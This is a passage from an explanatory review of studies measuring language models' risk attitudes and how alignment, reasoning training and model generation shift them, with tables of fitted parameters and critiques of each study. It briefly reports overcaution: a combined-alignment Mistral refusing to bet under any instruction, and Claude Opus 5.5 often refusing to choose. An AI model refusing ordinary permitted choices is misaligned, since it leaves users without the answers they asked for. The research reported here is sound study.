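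A more realistic test raises the same doubt. The researchers had each Mistral version read earnings calls from large American companies and predict whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the combined version, which they read as excessive caution. But a zero can mean either "no change" or "no information is provided", so the combined version may have found no answer in most passages. The versions trained on one goal predicted actual spending better than the original. A rise of one standard deviation in the harmlessness version's score was associated with roughly three times as much extra spending as the same rise in the original model's score.

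### Does the caution survive an instruction to take risks?

Ouyang and colleagues also told each version of Mistral to act as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. They conclude that alignment creates a persistent bias toward caution that instructions cannot easily override. Each cell below gives the average score when the prompt called for risk loving, followed by the average when it called for risk aversion:

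| Mistral version | Self-rating | Bet out of $10 | Gamble menu | Stock fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.04 / 3.97 | 8.76 / 1.78 | 5.37 / 3.01 | 7.23 / 3.56 |
| Harmlessness | 9.09 / 3.13 | 9.00 / 0.10 | 5.37 / 1.00 | 7.12 / 3.54 |
| Helpfulness | 10.00 / 4.37 | 8.62 / 3.92 | 2.06 / 2.00 | 8.70 / 4.53 |
| Honesty | 9.87 / 3.12 | 4.01 / 4.33 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 7.30 / 4.27 |
| All three | 6.22 / 4.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 3.92 / 3.61 |

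The claim holds only for the combined version, which bet nothing whether it was told to love risk or avoid it, and hardly changed its investment in the stock fund. The harmlessness version followed these instructions at least as well as the original on every task except the stock fund, where the two were nearly equal. It bet $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it. If training a model to avoid harm created lasting risk aversion, this version should have shown it most clearly.

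The original model also followed the instructions, which shows that it understood the tasks and that its baseline answers weren't purely random. But its answers varied a lot. When told to be risk neutral, it bet an average of $7.16 with a standard deviation of $3.81, while the harmlessness version bet an average of $4.39 with a standard deviation of $1.13.

On the gamble menu, the honesty and combined versions scored exactly 2 under both instructions, which means they always picked option B, an even chance of 24 or 36. This could reflect a stable preference, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion between about 1.2 and 3.5, but a model that answered "B" whatever the gambles were would get the same score. The honesty version's self-rating went from 3.12 to 9.87 between the two instructions, so the instruction did affect its answers, though not its choice of gamble.

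Models that developers have trained far more extensively obey such instructions readily. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, with prompts that were neutral or told the model to play a bold or cautious investor. A score of 23 to 28 counts as average. They also offered the models thousands of pairs of gambles and tested how well a fitted utility function could predict the choices:

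| Model | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60.1% |

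The gap between the bold and cautious scores grew from about 10 points in the base model to 27 in the instruct version for Llama, and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Under the neutral prompt, the instruct versions scored only two to four points lower than their base models, which is slightly more cautious. Random answers would land near the middle of the scale, so this small drop may reflect less noise in the instruct models rather than more caution.

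### More regular choices

The pairs of gambles give the clearest evidence that training after the base stage makes choices more regular. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs with different expected values and another 10,000 with equal ones. They fitted utility functions of several shapes to some of each model's choices and used the best one to predict the rest. When expected values differed, it correctly predicted 69.6% of the base Llama model's choices and 93.9% of the instruct version's. When they were equal, the figures were 63.9% and 83.0%. Expected value can't explain a preference between gambles that have the same one, so the instruct model must respond consistently to something else, most likely the spread of the outcomes.

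Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for choices over time, fit both Llama models best. With the settings fitted to the instruct model, it ranks single gambles almost exactly as constant relative risk aversion does with γ of about 3.5. Someone with that coefficient would value an even chance of $100 or $200 at about $123, so the instruct model looks strongly risk averse. But the ordinary constant-relative-risk-aversion function predicted only 56% of the same choices. When payoffs are in the hundreds and γ is high, its differences in utility are tiny, and the fitting procedure may have missed them.

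Wang and colleagues' fit doesn't establish how risk averse the base Llama model was, so it doesn't show that instruction tuning made Llama more risk averse. They estimated the base model's coefficient at 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Before looking at any choices, they had assumed a distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so the data barely changed the estimate. The base model may have had no measurable attitude to risk, in which case instruction tuning gave it one.

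The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The paper reports identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for the base and instruct models under six of the seven utility functions it lists. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the table may contain a copying error. On the pairs with equal expected values, the best accuracy was 68.6% for both models.

Both comparisons are harder to interpret because only the instruct models received their questions in a chat format. A base model that often picks an option because of its letter will look unpredictable under any utility function. The same problem affects other work on base and instruct pairs, including tests with the St. Petersburg gamble, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected value.

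Wang and colleagues also claim that models aligned with reinforcement learning from human feedback fit utility functions poorly, but their comparison doesn't support this. The claim rests on the poor fit of their third group, which consists of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist in mathematics, and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Elsewhere in the paper, they call both reasoning models. Their appendix describes a model from outside this group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as "trained to align with human preferences", though they count it as instruction-tuned. They also cut off every answer at 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, which leaves a reasoning model little room to work through a problem.

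A much larger comparison also suggests that training after the base stage makes simple choices more orderly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predict human decisions. The aligned models were better at predicting people's choices between lotteries and their moves in one-shot games. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and reciprocate, the base models beat the aligned ones by nearly ten to one. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment pulls predictions toward the normative answer, which helps only where people come close to it. However, the test measures how well models predict people, and a model that predicts a cautious choice might not make one itself.

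More regular choices can still violate expected utility. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback introduced or amplified several human-like biases, including the certainty effect, in which a chooser gives extra weight to an outcome because it is guaranteed. A model with this bias will look risk averse when one option is certain, but it may not be risk averse when both are gambles.

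The later training may also bring out tendencies that the base model already had. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning different base models on each other's instruction data. Biases that stay the same when the data is swapped likely come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning. The paper traces the biases to pretraining and finds that fine-tuning modifies them.

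### One model after each stage of training

The Olmo 3 models allow a direct test of preference training because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the version from each training stage. Ge and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter conversational model after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and after a final round of reinforcement learning. They fitted a risk parameter, where 1 is risk neutral and lower values are risk averse. When the prompt stated the odds, the parameter was 0.88 at all three stages, with 95% confidence intervals from about 0.86 to 0.89, so neither preference training nor the final stage changed the model's risk aversion.

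This is a closer test of a developer's preference training than fine-tuning on 178 ethics questions, but Ge and colleagues built all their questions from just three pairs of gambles, presented as gains and as losses. The narrow intervals reflect sampling error on those questions and can't show how the model would choose on others. When the prompt gave a history of past payoffs instead of stated odds, the parameter fell from 2.40 to 1.50 after preference training and then to 1.25. The 2.40 estimate had a confidence interval from 1.45 to 54.5, so the apparent fall is weak evidence of a real change. The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show the effect of that stage.

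Direct preference optimisation can change a model's attitude to risk when the training data are about risk. Wang and colleagues used utility functions to label the better option in pairs of gambles, then trained models to prefer it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to match a logarithmic, risk-averse function on 92.2% of new pairs and a strongly risk-seeking one on 98.3%. Its score on the financial questionnaire fell from 25.6 to 24.9 after the risk-averse training and rose to 28.9 after the risk-seeking training. Showing the models up to 40 examples in the prompt had no such effect. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a similar method, with 600 pairs in which the preferred answer is risk averse and the rejected one is risk neutral.

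The direction of the effect therefore depends on which answers the training rewards. Outsiders rarely know this for commercial models, so they can't tell whether preference training explains why Mikaelson and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 more risk averse than its peers, or why Opus 5.5 so often refused to choose.

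## Does training models to reason make them risk neutral?

Reasoning training rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, not any particular attitude to risk. Yet models trained this way choose the option with the higher expected value much more reliably than conversational models. This seems to be largely because they calculate the expected values before answering. It is much less clear that reasoning training makes a model risk neutral when it has to answer immediately.

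### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues ran the main comparison. Their 20 models included seven from leading developers, seven open models and six unfinished versions of the open Olmo 3 models. They also put the same gambles to 360 people in the United States. Every question came from one of three pairs:

| Pair | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 (worth $33.00 on average) | 34% chance of $96 (worth $32.64) |
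| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 (worth $4,000) | $3,500 for certain |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 (worth $0.70) | 20% chance of $4 (worth $0.80) |

Each pair also appeared as losses, which reverses the better option. Some prompts stated the odds, while others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from each gamble. The options appeared in both orders, and the models had to give their choice either alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times.

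Ge and colleagues then compared each model's choices with those of an expected-value maximiser. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for the conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles where people tend to depart from expected value. None of these models chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

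The order of the options barely changed the reasoning models' answers, and the gain or loss wording and the type of explanation made little difference to most of them. All three affected the conversational models. Much of the gap between conversational models and the maximiser may therefore have nothing to do with risk, since a model that picks whichever option comes first isn't responding to the gambles. People were closer to the reasoning models in how they responded to order and wording.

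### What a perfect score can show

Three pairs of gambles can't measure risk aversion precisely. Suppose a chooser values a payoff x at x^s, where s = 1 is risk neutral and a lower s is more risk averse. For gains, it makes the same choices as the maximiser if all three of these conditions hold:

0.33 × 100^s > 0.34 × 96^s, which requires s > 0.73

0.80 × 5000^s > 3500^s, which requires s > 0.63

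0.20 × 4^s > 0.10 × 7^s, which requires s < 1.24

Any s between 0.73 and 1.24 therefore gives a perfect score, and the same holds for losses if the chooser values them symmetrically. At s = 0.76, a chooser would value a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens at about 8 tokens, although the expected value is 10, so a model can be noticeably risk averse and still match the maximiser on every question.

A low score can also exaggerate the difference. If a model disagrees with the maximiser only on the first pair, for both gains and losses, its correlation with the maximiser on the stated-odds questions falls from 1 to 0.33, even though the two options in that pair differ by 36 cents on average. GPT-4.1's result on the token ladder corresponds to an s of about 0.71, which would produce exactly this disagreement.

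Ge and colleagues fitted s together with a parameter for how a model distorts probabilities and two for how decisively it chooses, one for gains and one for losses. With stated odds, their estimate of s for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, which suggests slight risk aversion. But the 95% confidence interval, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes that estimate and suggests risk seeking. This is probably because very different parameter values fit equally well. An s of 0.87 with a probability parameter of 0.81 reproduces all the maximiser's choices, and so does an s of 1.33 with a probability parameter of 1.16.

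The payoff histories give a better test because random draws turn the three pairs into many different comparisons. On these questions, the estimate of s was 1.01 for GPT-5.1, 0.99 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.98 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with narrow confidence intervals. This is the study's best evidence that leading reasoning models are close to risk neutral. The estimates for conversational models ranged from 0.83 for DeepSeek Chat to 1.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these models didn't share a tendency toward caution.

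Every leading model still behaved less like the maximiser when it saw histories than when it saw stated odds. The difference was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and dramatic for the conversational models. People, by contrast, came closer to the maximiser when they saw histories.

### Matched pairs of open models

Commercial reasoning and conversational models differ in many ways, so the claim that reasoning training causes the gap rests on three pairs of open models. In the table, a decisiveness near zero means random choice and 1,000 is the highest value the fit allowed. Each decisiveness cell gives the figure for gains, then the one for losses:

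| Model | s, stated odds | Decisiveness, stated odds | s, histories | Decisiveness, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 57 / 0.01 | 48 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 1,000 / 403 | 0.55 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.94 | 56 / 0.01 | 1.10 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.87 | 726 / 1,000 | 1.00 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 215 / 121 | 1.25 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
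| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.73 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the odds were stated, the reasoning model in each pair was far more decisive, and its choices were much closer to those of an expected-value maximiser. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. But s did not move consistently toward 1, and three pairs of gambles are too few to determine it. The comparison shows that reasoning models pick the higher expected value more reliably, which could happen without any change in how much risk they would accept.

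Results from prompts that give past payoffs instead of odds weaken the claim about mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, chose like the maximiser when the prompt stated the odds but erratically when it had to infer them. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was decisive and close to risk neutral in both cases.

The Allen Institute for AI first fine-tuned the Olmo reasoning model on worked examples, then used the result as the starting point for the Olmo conversational model. The conversational model therefore started with some reasoning training, but its choices were much less decisive after its own fine-tuning. It may have stopped applying a skill it had already learned, perhaps because it now wrote shorter answers.

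The two Olmo models already differed after supervised fine-tuning, before either had preference training or reinforcement learning. With stated odds, the reasoning model's decisiveness was 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses, compared with 309 and 130 for the conversational model. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems therefore can't explain most of this gap. Later training mattered more when the models were given histories instead of stated odds. There, the reasoning model's decisiveness for gains rose from about 22 after supervised fine-tuning to 1,000 after direct preference optimisation.

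Ge and colleagues also report that larger models tended to resemble both the maximiser and people more than smaller ones did. Their closest comparison of size is between the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both matched the maximiser almost perfectly when the odds were stated, so the larger model could hardly do better. The 30- and 32-billion-parameter models did better with histories than the 7-billion-parameter ones, but the Qwen models of different sizes also come from different generations. The study therefore doesn't establish that size alone brings a model closer to maximising expected value.

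### Trained weights or written steps?

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and also leads the model to write more before answering. Comparing two finished models can't separate the effects of these two changes. Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch off, which changes the writing but not the weights.

*Sparks of Rationality* reports such a test on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of paying out. The gamble's expected value was between 5% and 15% above or below the sure amount, and the prompt did not tell the models to maximise money.

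With thinking switched off, changing the expected value often had almost no effect on how frequently a model gambled. With thinking on, the models switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value equaled the sure amount. The 4-billion-parameter model's fitted utility was also close to a straight line, and the model treated probabilities almost at face value. Reasoning training therefore did not make the models' choices risk neutral when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The training may still matter, because it affects how well a model uses those written steps.

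Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps also keeps the weights fixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose an investment with a single token. A typical question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve were risk averse. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because the prompt stated the expected returns and a risk-neutral answer required no calculation.

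When Buchanan and Foster had four models write out their reasoning before choosing, the models' choices generally became more deterministic. The effect on risk aversion was mixed, and choices often depended more on the position of the options. Writing out reasoning may make a model risk neutral if it calculates an expected value, but not if it reasons about what a sensible investor would do.

Ge and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and changed only the kind of explanation they asked for. Asking for one sentence of explanation moved most models closer to the maximiser, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The second result may not be evidence against the value of calculation, because the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. The researchers did not test whether the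 order mattered.

Limits on answer length further complicate the comparisons. Wang and colleagues allowed only 50 tokens. Ge and colleagues allowed 1,024 but excluded answers without a valid choice, so their results may overrepresent cases in which a reasoning model finished quickly.

A full test would give the same gambles to models with and without reasoning training, and have each model answer both immediately and after writing out its steps. None of these studies includes all four combinations. The most direct evidence comes from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and it suggests that the written steps matter a great deal.

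### Where the rule stops

Reasoning models did not follow expected value in every kind of risky choice. *Sparks of Rationality* also had models choose between drawing from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and drawing from one with an unknown mix, with the same prize for drawing red from either. Most models almost always chose the urn with the known mix, even with thinking on. People also tend to avoid unknown odds, but much less strongly than the models did.

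This preference doesn't necessarily conflict with maximising expected value. If a model assigns equal probability to red and black in the unknown urn, both urns have the same expected value, and choosing either one maximises it. Raising the prize for the unknown urn would show whether the model would give up expected winnings for known odds.

Coin flips with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14 gave clearer evidence. Most people accept such a bet only if the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Qwen3-4B showed little of this loss aversion when thinking was on.

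Risk neutrality is the models' default on these questions rather than a fixed goal, since instructions could easily override it. Even with thinking on, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when the prompt told it to act afraid. It gambled more often when told to act angry, including when the gamble had the lower expected value.

*Sparks of Rationality* also reports that thinking made models comply more with the conditions for expected utility. But its example prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. Higher scores on those tests show that thinking models were better at pursuing an assigned goal, not that they had a coherent utility function of their own.

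### How closely do recent models follow expected value?

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, provide a broader test of recent models. They mainly studied models' reports of how gains and losses would feel, but they also had nine models choose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles. Outcomes ranged from 20 pence to £12, and some gambles involved losses. They gave each model 90 choices in each of 30 runs.

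The table shows how often each model gambled when the gamble had the higher, lower or same expected value. The last column shows how often a fitted risk-neutral model correctly predicted the choice:

| Model | Higher | Lower | Same | Predicted by risk neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% | 83.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% | 82.9% |
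| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 64.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 41.2% |

The last column makes the top models look less risk neutral than they are. About a fifth of the questions were ties, in which both options had the same expected value. Marks and Vollberg treated risk neutrality as predicting the gamble in every tie, but most language models usually took the sure option. Ties account for nearly all of GPT-5 nano's errors, and those errors are not evidence against risk neutrality.

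More flexible models, based on prospect theory, best fitted the choices of eight of the nine language models. Prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses differently and respond less to each extra pound as amounts grow. It fitted better partly because the language models preferred the sure option in ties. The risk-neutral model fitted GPT-5 nano's choices best only when one prompt listed all the gambles together, and GPT-5 nano then gambled in 44% of ties.

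These choices can rule out risk aversion that Ge and colleagues' three pairs would not detect. A chooser with s = 0.73 would value an even chance of £12 at about £4.64, so it would take a sure £5 instead, even though the gamble is worth £6 on average. GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and many of the sure amounts were within 20% of that value. When the two options had equal expected value, it preferred the sure one, which could still reflect very slight risk aversion.

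Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious. It turned down about one in six gambles with the higher expected value, but accepted only about one in nine with the lower. GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake, accepting more than half of the gambles with the lower expected value. Llama 4 Maverick's choices barely depended on expected value. The conversational models departed from expected value in different directions, as they did on the payoff histories.

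The results fit the idea that thinking before answering helps, but they don't isolate its effect. The models had to reply with only the chosen option, so a conversational model had to answer immediately, while a reasoning model could still think first. Marks and Vollberg did not compare the same model with and without thinking, and the nine models also differ in age, size and developer.

A model that usually follows expected value can do so less consistently when the context changes. Kimi K2.5 took only 73.9% of the gambles with the higher expected value, and took 26.1% of those with the lower, when the prompt included its previous questions and answers. The same change had little effect on GPT-5 nano.

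More reasoning doesn't seem to make a model's lottery choices a better guide to the advice it gives. Fish and colleagues found that lottery choices didn't predict advice at any of the three levels of reasoning they tested, so a model that calculates expected values correctly may still give cautious advice.

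## How have risk attitudes changed from one model generation to the next?

Recent OpenAI models follow expected value much more closely than older ones on small gambles at even odds. Newer models from Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Sonnet line have moved the same way, but other developers' models have not. OpenAI's models remain about as cautious as before on lotteries with very large prizes.

### OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

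The longest series comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who offered fifteen OpenAI models a sure 5 to 15 tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The models span five generations, each in three sizes: nano, mini and full. The researchers varied the answer format, the order of the options, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt or in separate ones. They also compared prompts that asked for an explanation before the choice with prompts that asked for the choice alone. Perfect neutrality on this ladder is 9.5 tokens, and the certainty equivalents they report include:

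| Size | Earlier generations | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.57 (GPT-4.1), 9.29 (GPT-5.1) | 9.49 |
| Mini | 7.23 (GPT-4), 10.02 (GPT-4.1) | within 0.5 of neutrality |
| Nano | 8.97 (GPT-4), 7.06 (GPT-5.4) | within 0.5 of neutrality |

About nine-tenths of the rise in the full-size models came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. GPT-4.1 is a conversational model and GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning training is an obvious possible cause, though not the only one.

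Risk attitudes changed less regularly across generations in the smaller models. Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini as risk seeking because its certainty equivalent was above 9.5. But 9.5 is the right benchmark only if a risk-neutral model always takes the sure amount when the two options are tied. If it breaks the tie at random, it will choose the sure amount half the time at 10 tokens, which is almost exactly where GPT-4.1 mini did. The nano models were closer to risk neutrality at GPT-4 than at GPT-5.4, which is harder to explain.

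The certainty equivalent also generally varied less in newer models, both when the researchers repeated a prompt and when they changed its format. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in every generation. GPT-5.4 nano and mini broke the pattern when the format changed, and Mikaelson and colleagues could not explain why. Random answering is unlikely to have caused the trend among full-size models, because it would have pushed GPT-4.1's choices toward the middle of the ladder, and they were well below it.

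An earlier part of the same product line shows a different kind of change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each play 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure outcome and an even-odds gamble. The prompt told the models to maximise their points, and some gambles could lose points. The researchers valued a gamble at

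U = 0.5 × gain^α − 0.5 × λ × loss^α

where α measures how quickly extra points lose value and λ measures how much more losses count than equal gains. They also estimated how consistently each model chose the option with the higher U, and whether it tended to gamble or avoid gambling whatever the amounts.

GPT-4o gambled more often than GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 more often still. In the fit, α did not differ significantly between the four models. The increase came instead from a lower λ, less noise and, in GPT-4.1, a tendency to gamble on possible gains whatever the amounts. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but its choices were less noisy and it gave losses less weight than gains. A fit with this many parameters can't separate the causes perfectly, and the result for α (p = 0.074) doesn't rule out a modest change. Still, the lack of a significant difference in α suggests that most of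 OpenAI's move toward neutrality on gambles without losses came after GPT-4.1.

### What switching off extended reasoning rules out

Mikaelson and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, the long chain of thought before the visible reply, for all fifteen OpenAI models, and GPT-5.6 was still risk neutral on the token gamble. Reasoning training may nevertheless have affected the result by changing the model's weights. Writing out steps may also have affected it, because some prompts asked the model to explain its thinking in the reply.

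The early models were closer to risk neutrality when they explained themselves before answering, and also when all eleven sure amounts appeared together. These differences had largely gone by GPT-5.6. The full-size model's average of 9.49 in the answer-only prompts suggests little risk aversion, unless risk-averse and risk-seeking answers cancelled out. The model seems able to find the neutral answer to this question without first writing out its reasoning.

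That is a modest achievement, because the gamble never changed and its expected value is half of 20. The odds and sure amounts varied in the questions where the small Qwen3 models, with thinking switched off, responded so little to expected value. The token grid doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would handle those questions without reasoning.

Extended reasoning may still make a large difference for the smallest models. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 nano valued the token gamble at 7.06, which is clearly risk averse. Fish and colleagues, who generally used medium reasoning, found the same model almost exactly risk neutral on small lotteries. The two studies worded their questions differently, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the evidence that models get closer to expected value when they can work through the numbers first.

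### Small lotteries and very large ones

Fish and colleagues also provide an independent check on the trend. They ask models for advice on whether to take a sure payment or a lottery with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10. They subtract the expected value from the certainty equivalent, divide by the $10 prize and average the results. A model that always picks the higher expected value, and takes the sure amount in a tie, scores −0.05/3, or about −0.017. This is because the sure amounts rise in whole dollars, so the model switches at $4.50 on the 50% lottery, $0.50 below the expected value, and at the expected value on the other two.

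GPT-4.1 scored −0.033. The full-size models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 scored between −0.010 and −0.020, and most of them matched the maximiser exactly. The newer models were also closer to risk neutrality on the token grid, but GPT-4.1's distance from neutrality here, as a share of the prize, is only about a sixth of its distance there. Its caution on the token gamble may be due in large part to prompts that allowed only a choice, since a request for advice lets the model work out the expected value in its reply.

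The trend disappears with larger prizes. Fish and colleagues also offered a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000, a 1% chance of $10 million and a 1% chance of $1 billion. For these lotteries, they divided the gap between a model's valuation and the expected value by the expected value. GPT-4.1 scored −0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that Mikaelson and colleagues also tested, scored −0.39, so on average both valued the lotteries at roughly 40% below their expected value. The full-size models released between them scored from −0.35 to −0.39.

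Most of this caution could come from the two 1% lotteries. In each, the lowest sure amount offered was a tenth of the expected value: $10,000 against a 1% chance of $10 million, and $1 million against a 1% chance of $1 billion. A model that follows expected value for the $1,000 prizes but always takes the sure amount over a 1% chance would score about −0.37 to −0.41, depending on how the researchers treat a model that never gambles. Nearly all the GPT scores are in or close to that range. So OpenAI's newer models may be risk neutral over $1,000 and still prefer a much smaller sure amount to a 1% chance of a very large prize, as GPT-4.1 apparently did.

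This is consistent with expected utility theory, but it means that the results at even odds describe only part of the models' behaviour. Unexpectedly, the full-size GPT-5.4 was also much more cautious than the smaller versions, scoring −0.35 against −0.06 for mini and −0.07 for nano.

### Adding a story to the numbers

Because real decisions come with details that a token game leaves out, Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote thirteen short scenarios, or vignettes. Each offers the same kind of choice as the token game, between a sure outcome and an even-odds gamble. Six concern people. In one, a medical policymaker chooses between a treatment that gives patients 8.5 more years on average and one that gives half of them 15 years and the other half 2. The other seven concern an AI system's own situation, such as its computing power, its reputation or how many decisions it may make without human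 review. The full test has 21 situations, including eight versions of the token game that vary who receives the tokens and what they are worth.

The payoffs in these situations differ in size and spread, which can affect a model's caution even without a story. Sixteen dollar gambles with no story test that effect separately. Each has an average payoff of $4, $20, $100 or $200, and its two outcomes are 15%, 40%, 70% or 100% above and below that average. For example, a gamble averaging $100 with a 40% spread pays $60 or $140.

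To compare dollars with years of life, they expressed every certainty equivalent (CE) as a position between the worst outcome L and the best outcome H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L)

A risk-neutral model has a u of about 0.5, and a lower figure means risk aversion. Each model's responses to the sixteen bare gambles were used to predict its u for any even-odds gamble of a given size and spread. The context effect is the model's actual u in a situation minus this prediction. A situation counted as changing the model's u only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay more than half a ladder step from zero.

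### Older and newer models from seven families

The researchers ran the full battery on one older and one newer model from each of seven families. In four families, the context of the story had almost no effect on the newer model. Context affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 situations, GPT-4o in 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 and DeepSeek V3 in 5. It affected their successors, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in at most one situation each.

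The models became more cautious in the one remaining situation, where a pension fund chooses between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The percentages understate this change because returns compound. The ladder treats a sure 7% as equal to the gamble, but after ten years the gamble multiplies the fund by 0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16 on average, which a sure return would match only at about 8.0% a year. A fund manager who was risk neutral about final wealth would therefore reject a sure 7%.

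The other three families were Llama, Kimi and GLM, developed by Meta, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more cautious on bare gambles than their predecessors, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4.6, and also more sensitive to the size and spread of the payoffs. Across the sixteen gambles, the gap between the highest and lowest predicted u widened from 0.025 to 0.108 in the Llama pair. In the GLM pair it went from 0.130 to 0.206, and between Kimi K2 and K3 it changed little. Converted into dollars, the newer models' results for an even chance of $400 or nothing were:

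| Newer model | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $172 |
| Kimi K3 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $123 |
| GLM-5.2 | $65 |

The gamble's expected value is $200, and $190 is effectively neutral because of the gaps between the sure amounts on offer. GLM-5.2 gave up about two-thirds of the expected value to avoid the gamble. Llama 4 Maverick is older than the other six models, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are recent, so newer models aren't necessarily risk neutral, even when the question contains only numbers.

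Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent overall. Context affected the older models in 65 of 131 usable situations and the newer ones in 43 of 141. But the decline came entirely from the four families that converged on expected value, where the number of affected situations fell from 39 to at most four. In the other three families, it therefore rose from 26 to at least 39.

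Part of that rise comes from how the study measures the effect of context. Llama 4 was cautious on bare gambles but close to risk neutral in 20 of the 21 situations, so its neutral answers count as departures from its own baseline. From their reading of its explanations, the researchers suggest that Llama 4 assumed an attitude to risk when it had no information about the decision maker, and that this attitude varied with the stakes. When a story supplied a person and a purpose, it usually chose by expected value.

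The researchers excluded sixteen of the older models' situations and six of the newer models' because the choices in them failed checks for orderliness. This removes some of the older models' most erratic behaviour, so the comparison probably understates how much more orderly the newer models' choices are.

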